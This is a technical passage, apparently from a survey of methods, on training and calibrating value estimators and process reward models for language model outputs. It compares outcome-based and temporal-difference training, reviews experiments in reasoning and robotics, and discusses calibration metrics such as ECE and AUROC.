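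|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Overconfident | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Constant | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Calibration alone is the wrong training goal. An algorithm could become perfectly calibrated by ignoring the text and always predicting the overall approval rate, but this constant estimator has the worst score.

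The overconfident estimator is also much easier to correct. A function that maps 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.4 makes it exact, but no function of the constant estimate can separate A from B. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove more generally that adjusting scores after training can reduce calibration error but cannot recover lost information.

The same estimator minimizes both squared error and log loss, but the two losses may rank imperfect estimators differently, as Bröcker (2008) warns in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*. Suppose an estimator gives 0.99 after A and the correct 0.4 after B. Its Brier score is 0.22, better than the constant estimator's 0.24. Its log loss is 0.80, worse than the constant estimator's 0.67, because log loss heavily penalizes near-certain forecasts of success for the 20 percent of A outputs that fail.

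An estimator trained on final outcomes can fail to beat a constant prediction. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) trained estimators to predict, partway through a robot's attempt at a task, whether the attempt would succeed. They proved that the exact value minimizes the expected Brier score at every point in the attempt. But on tasks held out from training, several of the estimators trained with log loss on final outcomes did little or no better than a constant set to the average success rate.

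### How many rollouts a label needs

A single rollout gives a crude but unbiased label. *Length Value Model* (2026) trains on such labels to forecast how much longer an output will run, computing a target at every token from the output's final length.

Using more rollouts does not change the target. If K rollouts from one prefix receive the judgments J₁, …, J_K, with average J̄, then

Σ (v − Jₖ)² = K(v − J̄)² + a term that does not depend on v.

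Training on the average of eight judgments is therefore equivalent to training on the eight judgments separately. This also holds for log loss, which is linear in the label. A designer still has to decide whether to run eight rollouts from one prefix or one rollout from each of eight prefixes. Using eight prefixes covers more text, and the noise can still average out if the estimator gives similar prefixes similar values.

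Precision matters more when a program uses the labels themselves. The standard error of a success rate measured from K rollouts is √(p(1 − p)/K), where p is the true success rate.

| True success rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (after A) | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 (largest error) | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 (after B) | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

B would appear to match or beat A about 7 percent of the time with eight rollouts each, even though A succeeds twice as often. Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) compares the possible next tokens at a point in a model's reasoning by sampling several completions after each. If two tokens led to success rates of 0.61 and 0.59, measuring that gap with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 4,800 rollouts per token.

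### Soft and hard labels

Soft labels, which record the share of successful rollouts, keep the exact value as the target. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses them with log loss on about 200,000 reasoning traces and argues that labels near 0.5 are uncertain and so contribute weaker gradients. Their gradients are weaker only when the estimate is already near 0.5. If the estimator's output passes through the logistic function, the gradient with respect to that function's input is the estimate v minus the label. At an estimate of 0.9, a label of 0.5 therefore produces a gradient four times as large as a label of 1 does. The larger gradient is appropriate, because the estimator should learn a success rate of one half as it would any other, and with enough rollouts a label of 0.5 is quite precise.

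Hard labels turn the success rate into a 1 or a 0. The lenient rule in the previous section gives a 1 if any rollout succeeds. A stricter cutoff can produce overconfident estimates. If a prefix needed at least five successes out of eight, the average label would be 0.94 after A and 0.17 after B, so an estimator that learned these targets perfectly would be overconfident. A hard label also discards the number of successes. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models that number as a binomial draw and finds that positive labels based on few successes are the least reliable.

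Even so, hard labels did at least as well as soft ones in most of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, who sampled eight completions from each reasoning step. Before the data was filtered, models trained on either kind of label scored 40.2 at finding the first faulty step. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the examples where a language model's judgment of the error's location matched the rollouts, cutting the set from 3 million to 1.5 million. On the filtered data, hard labels did substantially better than soft ones. Requiring more than one successful completion for a positive hard label made the results worse.

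Their explanation is that a correct step should be labeled 1 even if the model later makes a mistake, so a soft label below 1 is noise. That is right for a step checker, but a forecast of the final judgment should account for the chance of later mistakes.

Their test of choosing the best of eight answers also multiplied each answer's step scores, which suits step checkers better than forecasters. Successive forecasts concern the same verdict, so multiplying them counts the same doubts repeatedly. An approved output that begins with A would get 0.6 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.48, although its last estimate is 1. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and found that for models trained on rollout labels, the last step's score worked significantly better than the product.

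### One verdict for many prefixes

One verdict on a finished output can label each of its prefixes, because the rest of the output is itself a rollout from that prefix. This avoids sampling separate rollouts at every token, which would take far too much compute.

Yang and Klein (2021, *FUDGE*) used this shortcut to steer text toward an attribute such as formality. They trained a classifier on every prefix, labeled with the finished text's attribute, and multiplied the base model's probability for each candidate token by the classifier's forecast. In one test, the method had to complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets in the right meter and end the sentence. Yang and Klein assumed that meter, rhyme and sentence ending are roughly independent, so they trained a separate classifier for each and combined the forecasts. The classifiers learned from 10 million samples of GPT-2 text,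 which contained almost no correct couplets. A rule-based checker accepted 44 percent of the guided lines, none of the unguided ones and 45 percent of Shakespeare's own. For one line that had to rhyme with "fear", the method generated "pretty" first so that "clear" would land on the tenth syllable.

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) extended the method from attributes to any numerical reward, using squared error. They proved that training on the noisy final rewards leads to a stationary point of the loss for training on the exact values. The noise averages out because, for a given prefix, the expected gradient depends on J only through its average, V(x). The proof requires the base model to have written the completions. If people or another model wrote them, the estimator learns how often those writers succeed.

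Because all the tokens in an output share one verdict, an output with 10,000 tokens supplies 10,000 labels but only one independent outcome. In the two-token example, 1,000 outputs give an estimate of the approval rate at the start with a standard error of 0.015, and longer outputs would not reduce that error. A large estimator could also memorize the verdicts of individual training outputs, which would lower the training loss without improving its forecasts.

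*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) raises a different objection, that a shared label ignores how much each prefix contributed to the outcome. It instead proposes matching the reward to an aggregate of the estimates along the output. But prefixes that share a label in one output can still have different estimates. Prefix A, for example, also occurs in outputs with the opposite verdict, and its labels still average 0.8.

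If the aggregate loss averages the value estimates, exact values don't minimize it. Along an approved output that begins with A, the exact values are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which average 0.8 rather than the reward of 1. An estimator that gave 0 to every unfinished prefix and three times the reward to the completed output would fit perfectly. Such a loss might still produce useful guidance, but the estimates that minimize it need not be forecasts.

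### A value model for long reasoning

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied outcome training to mathematical reasoning thousands of tokens long. Four DeepSeek models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, wrote 14 partial solutions to each problem. Wang and colleagues cut each one at four random points and had the 1.5-billion-parameter model finish it once from each cut. A program checked the answers, giving 56 verdicts per problem. After filtering, the dataset contained 2.5 million traces with more than 30 billion tokens.

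Separating the models that begin a solution from the one that finishes it is useful. The estimator learns about prefixes written by the first group, but it forecasts the finishing model's chance of success. Here the finishing model is the small one, even when a larger model wrote the prefix.

The value model, which also has 1.5 billion parameters, predicts which of three outcomes will follow each prefix: a correct answer, an incorrect answer, or no answer before the length limit. The predicted probability of a correct answer is the value estimate. Training applies log loss at every token of the rollout. Wang and colleagues state that the best possible classifier would give the exact value. That would be true if the loss weighted every labeled prefix equally, but their formula divides each rollout's loss by its length, so a prefix counts for less when a long completion follows it.

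Length is related to the verdict here because running out of tokens counts as failure. On the test problems, up to half of the small model's answers reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens. If failed rollouts were twice as long as successful ones, the best estimates in the two-token example would be 0.89 after A and 0.57 after B, instead of 0.8 and 0.4. Gneiting's general treatment of weighted losses also implies that outcome-dependent weights change the target.

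The filtering pushes in the same direction. Wang and colleagues removed every problem on which all 56 rollouts failed, about a tenth of the total, partly to discard unanswerable questions. A problem that the small model solves 1 percent of the time would survive this filter 43 percent of the time, and when it did, its measured success rate would average 2.3 percent.

Neither distortion necessarily does much harm to a search that only compares estimates. The search samples continuations of 4,096 tokens, keeps the half with the highest estimates and repeats. It then chooses among the finished answers by a vote weighted by their value estimates. Wang and colleagues tested it on four high-school mathematics competitions with a budget of 256 sampled answers per problem.

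| Method, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model writing the answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 19.4% |
| Majority vote | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by value estimates | 43.2% |
| Search and weighted vote, with a Bradley–Terry reward model | 42.3% |
| Search and weighted vote, with the value model | 45.7% |

Wang and colleagues trained the Bradley–Terry model on the same data, so the difference between the last two rows is evidence for forecasting the verdict over learning from pairs. When they chose continuations at random during the search but kept the weighted vote, accuracy fell. The estimates therefore helped partway through the reasoning as well as at the end.

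The same value model raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter writer to 56.4 percent, compared with 50.5 percent for majority voting. For a 14-billion-parameter writer the gain was only 1.4 points, and on one of the four competitions accuracy fell from 67.0 to 59.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the larger model's reasoning looks less like the value model's training data. The choice of target may contribute too, since the larger model may easily finish a prefix that the small model would probably fail to finish.

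## Training estimates on later estimates

A final judgment is a noisy label for an early prefix because it also depends on everything the base model writes afterward. The value one token later is less noisy. In the two-token example, the outcome label for the prompt is 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.24, while the exact value after the first token is 0.8 or 0.4, with a variance of 0.04. Both average 0.6, so an estimator could learn the prompt's value from either, but it would need fewer examples if trained on the later value.

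Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains an estimator on its own later estimates because exact values are not available as labels. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used a form of this idea before Sutton (1988) developed it into a general method of prediction in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*. Sutton proved that the method converges in special cases. He also argued that for most real-world prediction problems it needs less memory and less peak computation than conventional training, and predicts more accurately. Text differs from many of those problems in a way that weakens the claim about accuracy.

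### The update

Suppose the base model extends a prefix x by one token to x′. The TD error is

δ = V̂(x′) − V̂(x),

where the final judgment takes the place of V̂(x′) if x′ is a completed output. The simplest method, TD(0), adds a fraction α of this error to the current estimate. If the estimate is 0.5 at the start and 0.8 after token A, an update with α = 0.1 raises the starting estimate to 0.53.

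With a neural network, training instead adjusts the parameters to reduce a squared error or log loss, with V̂(x′) as the label. Predicting the average label minimizes either loss, so the updates stop pushing an estimate up or down, on average, once it equals the average estimate one token later. Exact values satisfy this prefix-level martingale condition, so their TD errors average zero at every prefix, though individual errors can still be large. After A, for example, the exact value rises by 0.2 with probability 0.8 and falls by 0.8 with probability 0.2.

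Training has to treat the label as a fixed number, because otherwise it can reduce the loss by pulling the later estimate toward the earlier one. In the two-token example, choosing all the estimates together to minimize the squared TD errors gives 0.7 after A and 0.5 after B, instead of the correct 0.8 and 0.4, because this lowers the sum of the average squared errors at the two steps from 0.24 to 0.22. To prevent this, Controlled Decoding doesn't pass gradients through the label, and Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compute labels with an older copy of the estimator, which they update periodically.

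TD(0) and training on final judgments are the two ends of a range. For an output of T tokens, write xₜ for the prefix after t tokens and δₜ for the TD error at the next step. The intermediate estimates cancel when the errors are added up, so

J − V̂(xₜ) = δₜ + δₜ₊₁ + … + δ_{T−1}.

Outcome training corrects an estimate by this whole sum, and TD(0) corrects it by the first term alone. TD(λ) multiplies the error k steps ahead by λᵏ, for some λ between 0 and 1. This is the same as training toward a blend of later estimates and the final judgment,

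(1 − λ) · [ V̂(xₜ₊₁) + λV̂(xₜ₊₂) + … + λ^{T−t−2}V̂(x_{T−1}) ] + λ^{T−t−1} · J.

A λ that suits short sequences can be far too low for text. With λ = 0.8, the final judgment has a weight of 0.13 when ten steps remain, but almost none when a thousand remain. A weight of 0.5 at that distance would require a λ of about 0.9993. Designers can reduce this problem by updating once per reasoning step rather than once per token.

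### The final judgment as an anchor

Before the last token, TD errors only compare estimates with one another. An estimator that gives every unfinished prefix the same value, whether 0.1 or 0.9, has no TD error until the end. Only the comparison with the final judgment shows that both constants are wrong. Without that comparison, TD training would not move any constant estimate toward the exact values.

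Training on final judgments corrects the estimates just before the end, training on those corrected estimates corrects the ones before them, and so on. This can be slow. Suppose we store the estimates in a lookup table, with a separate number for every prefix, and compute each round's labels from the previous round's estimates. With TD(0), the judgment of a 1,000-token output would take 1,000 rounds to affect the estimate for the prompt. A higher λ shortens the delay. A neural network can also shorten it, because changing one estimate changes others.

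Training an estimator on its own estimates, called bootstrapping, also passes any bias in later estimates to earlier ones. If an imperfect network overshoots its label by 0.001 at every prefix, its estimate 200 tokens from the end will be 0.2 too high. With outcome labels, the same fitting error would leave every estimate only 0.001 too high. TD thus reduces noise in the labels but risks adding bias, so it is worthwhile only if it removes enough noise.

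### When later estimates save data

*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) works out how much noise training on later estimates removes. It compares this method with a direct one on processes that move at random among a finite number of states and whose future depends only on the current state. Both methods use lookup tables and the same recorded paths. The direct method estimates a state's value as the average reward that followed visits to it.

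Their main example is a store testing 100 versions of a web page. Some visitors click through to a checkout page, and a few of those buy something. The direct method estimates each version's sales rate from that version's visitors alone. TD multiplies the version's click rate by the sales rate at checkout, which it estimates from the visitors to all 100 versions. If 10 percent of visitors click and 5 percent of those buy, TD's mean squared error is about one-eighteenth of the direct method's.

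The general result uses a measure of how much data the states share. For a state s and a later state s′, take the expected number of visits to s′ that come after s, and divide it by the expected number of all visits to s′. For the checkout page and any one version of the web page, this share is 1/100. Averaging the shares over the states that follow s gives the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient, C(s). The average gives more weight to states that s often leads to and to states where the next change in value is most uncertain. As the number of recorded paths grows,

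(TD's mean squared error at s) ÷ (the direct method's) → C(s).

A coefficient near 0 means many paths reach the same later states without passing through s, so TD can learn about those states from the extra data. If the coefficient is 1, there is no extra data and TD offers no benefit.

TD can help even more with estimating the difference between two values, which guided generation uses to choose between tokens. Once paths from two states reach a common state, both estimates depend on the same later estimate, and any error in it cancels in the subtraction. Cheikhi and Russo call the expected time until the paths meet, under the most favorable pairing of paths, the trajectory crossing time. They prove that TD's squared error for the difference is at most proportional to this time, while the direct method's grows with the full length of the paths. In a simulation with five states per layer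 and 120 steps, TD's squared error was about 5 times smaller than the direct method's for individual values and up to 100 times smaller for differences.

In another simulation, paths from different starting states stayed separate for a set number of steps before meeting. The later they met, the less TD helped. When they met only at the end, both methods produced identical estimates.

### Prefixes never merge

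Text is like that last case. A prefix contains its whole history, so two outputs that differ in their first token have different prefixes from then on, even if every later token is the same. The prefixes form a tree whose branches never rejoin, so every output that reaches a given prefix has passed through the same earlier ones. The pooling coefficient is therefore 1 at every prefix. Cheikhi and Russo likewise note that if the store's checkout state also records which page the visitor saw, no data is shared and TD behaves like the direct method.

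Suppose a lookup table for the two-token example learns from 100 outputs. Of these, 52 begin with A, and the judge approves 41 of them. The other 48 begin with B, and the judge approves 20. Outcome training estimates the value at the start as 61/100 = 0.61. TD estimates 41/52 after A and 20/48 after B, which gives a starting value of

0.52 × 41/52 + 0.48 × 20/48 = 0.61.

The counts cancel in this way at every prefix of any such tree. Language models allow one small improvement that the web page does not, because the base model's next-token probabilities are known. Replacing the observed shares of 0.52 and 0.48 with the true probability of 0.5 changes the estimate to 0.603 and removes about one-sixth of its variance. The remaining variance comes from the verdicts after each token, and TD has no extra verdicts to learn from.

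Any larger gain must come from an estimator that treats different prefixes alike. Two solutions to an equation might begin differently and arrive at the same simplified form. If a neural network gives both the same estimate at that point, outputs with one opening can improve the estimate for the other. A rare opening would benefit most, since few outputs that begin with it have been judged.

Merging prefixes with different prospects loses information, and TD spreads that loss to earlier estimates. The earlier estimator that uses only the latest token gives 0.6 after a filler token, whatever came before it. Outcome training still gives 0.8 after A and 0.4 after B, but TD(0) trains both toward the filler's estimate and ends with 0.6 everywhere. This is the constant estimator, which has no drift but cannot separate A from B.

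This agrees with older theory. Cheikhi and Russo note that when an estimator cannot represent every value exactly, the main guarantee for TD is convergence to estimates with a larger mean squared error than outcome training reaches. However, TD may get close to its limit with less data. For text, which method does better depends on which prefixes a network treats alike, so experiments have to settle the question.

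### Two versions of Controlled Decoding

An early comparison on text comes from Controlled Decoding, whose outcome-trained scorer has a TD counterpart, CD-Q. In place of the estimate after the one token that happened to come next, Mudgal and colleagues use the average over every token the base model might choose,

Σ p(a | x) · V̂(xa),

and they use the reward itself once the output is complete. The outcome-trained version, CD-FUDGE, needs completions from the base model. CD-Q can train on other writers' text, known as off-policy data, because its labels already use the base model's probabilities.

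That flexibility can introduce its own bias. If all the training outputs begin with A, no verdict ever corrects the estimate after B, but that estimate still counts for half of the label at the start. If the network happens to estimate 0.9 after B instead of 0.4, TD will train the starting estimate toward 0.85 instead of 0.6.

Training can also amplify the error. Suppose an estimator has one parameter, w, and assigns the value w to a prefix x and 2w to the prefix xa. The base model always follows x with a, and the judge always rejects the result, so w should be 0. If the training outputs never contain xa, TD moves w toward 2w. Since 2w then rises too, any positive w grows without limit. An estimator confined to probabilities would drift toward 1 instead. Researchers found examples of such divergence in the 1990s. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), covers the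 problem under its usual name, the "deadly triad" of bootstrapping, off-policy data and an estimator that generalizes. Mudgal and colleagues note that a simple modification of CD-Q provably converges.

Their first experiment rewarded long responses because length is easy to measure without error. They sampled several blocks of tokens at a time and kept the block with the highest estimate. Choosing among 6 blocks with CD-Q produced responses about as long as choosing the longest of 50 complete responses, for a similar departure from the base model. CD-FUDGE did much worse. Its predictions of length were also much noisier, and Mudgal and colleagues suspect that this is why. However, they measured the noise on completed responses, where there is nothing left to forecast, so the comparison provides little evidence about estimates for partial outputs.

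No such difference appeared for helpfulness and harmlessness, so TD clearly helped with only one of the two rewards. On 1,500 test pairs of complete responses, CD-Q agreed with people's preferences 63.1 percent of the time and CD-FUDGE 62.9 percent, a gap much smaller than the standard error of about 1.2 points. The reward model that supplied their training labels agreed 70.9 percent of the time. Both methods substantially improved on the base model when choosing among blocks.

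### Smoothness and accuracy

A newer method makes small TD errors a goal in themselves. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *TDRM* that existing reward models lack temporal consistency, because the score of one reasoning step often has little to do with that of the next. They trained process reward models for mathematics with TD and compared them with ScalarPRM, which was trained conventionally. The average size of the TD error between steps was 0.174 for TDRM and 0.281 for ScalarPRM.

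They then had each reward model choose the best of many candidate answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. ScalarORM, another baseline, is a reward model that scores complete answers.

| Model and number of candidates | ScalarORM | ScalarPRM | TDRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, best of 128 | 52.0% | 53.4% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, best of 1,024 | 54.8% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
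| Llama 3.1 8B, best of 128 | 42.2% | 44.4% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, best of 1,024 | 42.8% | 44.8% | 45.6% |

TDRM did best in three of the four comparisons. Its largest lead over ScalarPRM was 2.2 points, about the standard error of a single accuracy score on 500 problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, it led 73.2 to 71.3 percent. Gains were larger, up to 23.7 percent, in tree search, which uses the scores to choose among partial solutions.

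The smaller TD errors do not show that the estimates are more accurate. In the two-token example, the exact values change by an average of 0.30 per token in absolute terms. The constant estimate of 0.6 changes by an average of only 0.24, including its jump to the verdict, so it is smoother than the exact values. A good forecast should fall sharply when a solution makes a fatal mistake, and the martingale conditions allow this if the fall was unpredictable.

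TDRM's labels also differ from those of ordinary TD. Each label adds a reward for the current step to a later estimate, then limits the sum to the range from 0 to 1. By the published formula, the reward is between 1 and 2 for a correct step and between −10 and 0 for an incorrect one. When the later estimate comes from the next step, the label is therefore 1 for every correct step, regardless of that estimate. An exact value would be lower wherever the base model might still go wrong. This one-step version had the best result, the 58.4 percent in the table, compared with 56.2 and 56.8 percent for versions that used estimates from two and three steps ahead.

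Zhang, Cai and colleagues also used TDRM's scores as part of the reward in reinforcement learning. They combined TDRM with a check of the final answer but used ScalarPRM alone. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 23.8 percent for the combination, 23.3 percent for the answer check alone and close to 0 for ScalarPRM. The answer check could therefore account for nearly all of the difference between the combination and ScalarPRM.

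### Calibration tests on robots

The most direct tests of TD for calibrating forecasts come from robotics. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues score forecasts of a robot's success with the sequential Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast at step t and the eventual result. They prove that the exact value minimizes this score, but the proof doesn't show whether it is better to learn that value from outcomes or from later estimates.

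For an episode with T steps and result y, their TD loss is

Σ (f(hₜ) − f⁻(hₜ₊₁))² + (f(h_T) − y)²,

where hₜ is the history so far, f is the estimator, f⁻ is its older copy, and the sum runs over all steps before the last. The final term is the anchor. They compared this loss with log loss on the final result for four robot control models, in simulation and on two kinds of real robot, and averaged the results over 21 ways of dividing the tasks between training and testing.

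The table shows the number of settings in which TD did better on tasks held out from training. Ranking refers to how well the forecasts separated failures from successes early in an episode.

| Estimator and its input | Better Brier score with TD | Better ranking with TD |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, action probabilities | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Recurrent network, internal features | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
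| Feedforward network, internal features | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

TD sometimes improved the Brier score substantially. For a recurrent network that took the π0 model's internal features as input, the score fell from 0.172 to 0.097. In the one setting where TD made the recurrent network worse, the score rose from 0.148 to 0.163. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of loss, since the TD version trained on squared error, which the Brier score also measures, while the other version trained on log loss.

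The ranking results are less favorable. The feedforward network reads only the current features, while the recurrent one can carry information forward from earlier steps. Based on the filler example, we would expect TD to make a forgetful estimator's values more consistent but less informative. The results fit that expectation, though the experiment did not isolate memory as the cause. This may matter less for a value model built on a language model, which can read the whole prefix at every step.

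Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose among ten sampled actions at each step. On three unseen tasks, the robot succeeded 55 percent of the time with the TD-trained estimator and 50 percent with the outcome-trained one. The TD forecasts did not transfer between environments. An estimator trained in simulation had a Brier score of 0.413 on a real robot, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5.

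### Labels from a separate estimator

Bootstrapping has another weakness when the estimator learns from the same episodes it labels. A large network can partly memorize how each training episode ended. Its estimates late in a successful episode will then be too high, and TD will train earlier estimates on them as if they were independent evidence.

In *Calibrating World Action Models*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) avoid this by cross-fitting. They divide the training scenes into two halves and train a TD(λ) estimator on each, with λ = 0.8. Each estimator then labels the half it has not seen, and a third estimator trains on all these labels with log loss. They prove that, for any λ, the true success probabilities are the only estimates that this kind of training leaves unchanged. The proof assumes episodes of bounded length and works backward from the last step.

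They tested the method on a robot controller that performs actions in short batches. One test measured calibration error, the average gap between estimated and actual success rates, over 5,000 episodes. The other used 1,000 pairs of actions taken from the same state, one leading to success and the other to failure, and measured how often the estimator gave the successful action the higher estimate.

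| Training labels | Calibration error | Correct choices between actions |
|---|---|---|
| Final results | 6.8% | 72.4% |
| TD(λ), same scenes | 8.7% | 81.9% |
| TD(λ), cross-fitted | 3.1% | 86.7% |

Ordinary TD greatly improved the choices but worsened the calibration, while cross-fitting improved both. Cheikhi and Russo's theory would predict the improvement in choices if different actions soon lead to similar states. The paired test closely resembles guided generation, since both compare next steps from the same starting point. But these figures come from one controller on one simulated benchmark, and the feedforward results of Francis-Meretzki and colleagues show that TD can also improve overall scores while making rankings worse.

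The proofs carry over to text, because a prefix contains its whole history and outputs have a maximum length, but the gains may not be the same size. A robot can pick up a cup in two ways and put it in the same place, after which the earlier difference hardly matters. Two different text prefixes don't lead to a shared state like this unless the network treats them alike. The real-robot episodes in one of the datasets used by Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also lasted only 50 steps, far fewer than the tokens in a long piece of reasoning, so errors had fewer steps in which to accumulate. The researchers leave language models to future work.

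Cross-fitting looks like the easiest of these methods to adapt to text, because memorized verdicts are as much a danger there as in robotics. The two halves of the data would need different prompts, since outputs for the same prompt can share a correct answer, which an estimator could memorize from one half and recognize in the other. The method would also require training three estimators instead of one.

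## Checking estimates against final judgments

A tester sets aside whole prompts, because memorized verdicts can spoil a test as easily as they spoil training labels. The base model writes several outputs for each held-out prompt, the tester cuts them off at various points, and the base model completes each prefix again. The judge rates the completions, and the tester compares the average rating with the estimate. The model, sampling settings, length limit and judge should all match those used for the final judgments the estimate is supposed to forecast.

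One completion per prefix is enough to test outcome calibration, and the output's original ending supplies one for free. Several rollouts from the same prefix allow a stronger test. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) cautions that the share of successful rollouts is itself only an estimate of the success probability. If K rollouts from a prefix with exact value p succeed at a rate of p̂, an estimate v has an expected squared error of

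E[ (v − p̂)² ] = (v − p)² + p(1 − p)/K.

With eight rollouts, sampling noise would give even the exact values after the first token of the two-token example an apparent mean squared error of 0.025. Subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/(K − 1) for each prefix removes this noise on average. The remainder is the squared distance from the exact value, which averages 0.01 for the overconfident estimator and 0.04 for the constant one. Repeated rollouts therefore reveal the constant estimator's error, even though it satisfies outcome calibration.

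Testers should also compare estimates with success rates separately by position in the output and by difficulty, because errors can cancel out in the overall average. If the base model solves 90 percent of easy problems and 30 percent of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, a constant estimate of 0.6 matches the overall success rate but is 0.3 too low for easy problems and 0.3 too high for hard ones.

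The groups must depend only on information available when the estimator makes its forecast. Outputs can be grouped by step number, but not by "halfway through the output", because the final length isn't known yet. Grouping by difficulty can also mislead if the same rollouts are used to label prompts and to measure their success rates. Suppose every prompt has a true success rate of 0.5, and a tester labels as hard those with at most two successes in eight rollouts. The hard prompts would have an average measured success rate of 0.22, so a perfect estimate of 0.5 would look far too high. Using separate rollouts to assign the difficulty labels avoids this.

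### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of such a test is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts estimates into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compares the average estimate in each bin with the average judgment:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · | average estimate in bin b − average judgment in bin b |,

where n_b is the number of prefixes in bin b and n is the total. An ECE of 0.1 means that the bins' averages miss by 10 percentage points, with larger bins counting for more.

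ECE doesn't measure how informative estimates are, so testers often also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5. The table adds a fourth estimator to the two-token example, which gives B a slightly higher estimate than A, and calculates ECE using ten bins of equal width.

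| Estimator | After A | After B | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| Overconfident | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.210 | 0.71 |
| Constant | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Backward | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.245 | 0.29 |

The backward estimator has a much lower ECE than the overconfident one, even though it ranks the prefixes in the wrong order and is off by about 0.2 on each. Its two estimates fall in the same bin, where the error on A cancels most of the error on B. Putting them in separate bins would raise its ECE to 0.21.

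Narrow bins can instead make accurate estimates look miscalibrated, because each bin holds few verdicts. With 1,000 independent verdicts spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone would give the exact values an ECE of about 0.03, and with a hundred bins, about 0.1. Prefixes from one output share a verdict, so they don't count as independent observations.

### Calibration without knowledge

The constant estimator earns its perfect ECE by knowing only the overall approval rate. Two theorems show how little a calibrated forecaster may know.

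In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid considered forecasters who assign probabilities to a whole sequence of events and update them by Bayes's rule as the outcomes arrive. He proved that they must be certain, by their own probabilities, that they will be calibrated in the long run. A forecaster with a false theory is as certain of this as one with a true theory, so only real outcomes can distinguish the two. The theorem also applies to any subset of forecasts selected on information available beforehand, such as those made on Mondays. Testers who group estimates by position or difficulty are checking calibration on such subsets.

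In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of yes-or-no events without knowing anything about them, even if an opponent chooses the events to ruin the forecaster's record. The forecaster has to randomize. Otherwise, the opponent could make an event happen whenever the forecast was below 0.5 and prevent it whenever the forecast was 0.5 or higher.

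One method is to forecast only multiples of 0.1 and record how often the event happens after each forecast. If one of these values matches its record, the forecaster uses it. If none does, there must be two neighboring values, such as 0.3 and 0.4, where events have happened too often after the lower forecast and too rarely after the higher one. The forecaster then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that depend on the size of the two errors, which keeps either error from building up. A program that learned each verdict before making the next forecast could use this method to become calibrated, to within the spacing of its forecasts, without reading the outputs.

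### How far process reward models overestimate success

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, ran the rollout test on process reward models. Six language models each wrote eight solutions per problem, then completed every prefix of those solutions eight times. The problems came from MATH500 and the harder 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 60 problems across the two years. Park and colleagues compared the completions' success rates with scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was then the best small open process reward model on a standard benchmark.

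The scores were far too high, especially on AIME. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.11 on MATH500 and 0.51 on AIME. Overestimates accounted for 71 to 92 percent of the squared error on MATH500, depending on the language model, and for at least 96 percent on AIME.

This may be largely because Zhang, Zheng and colleagues built the Qwen scorer to check steps, not to forecast final answers. The scorer also receives no information about which model will finish the solution.

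Park and colleagues repaired the scores with quantile regression. They fine-tuned the scorer, separately for each language model, on rollouts from 500 other MATH problems, and replaced its single output with estimates of the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success rate. For a measured success rate p̂ and an estimate q of the percentile at level β, the loss is

β · max(0, p̂ − q) + (1 − β) · max(0, q − p̂).

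At β = 0.1, an overestimate is penalized nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size, so training lowers q until only about a tenth of similar prefixes have success rates below it. Such estimates are percentiles of the success rate across prefixes that the scorer cannot distinguish. Percentiles of a single verdict would usually be 0 or 1.

The table gives the ECE before and after the repair, using the 50th percentile as the estimate.

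| Model finishing the solutions | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | AIME before | AIME after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
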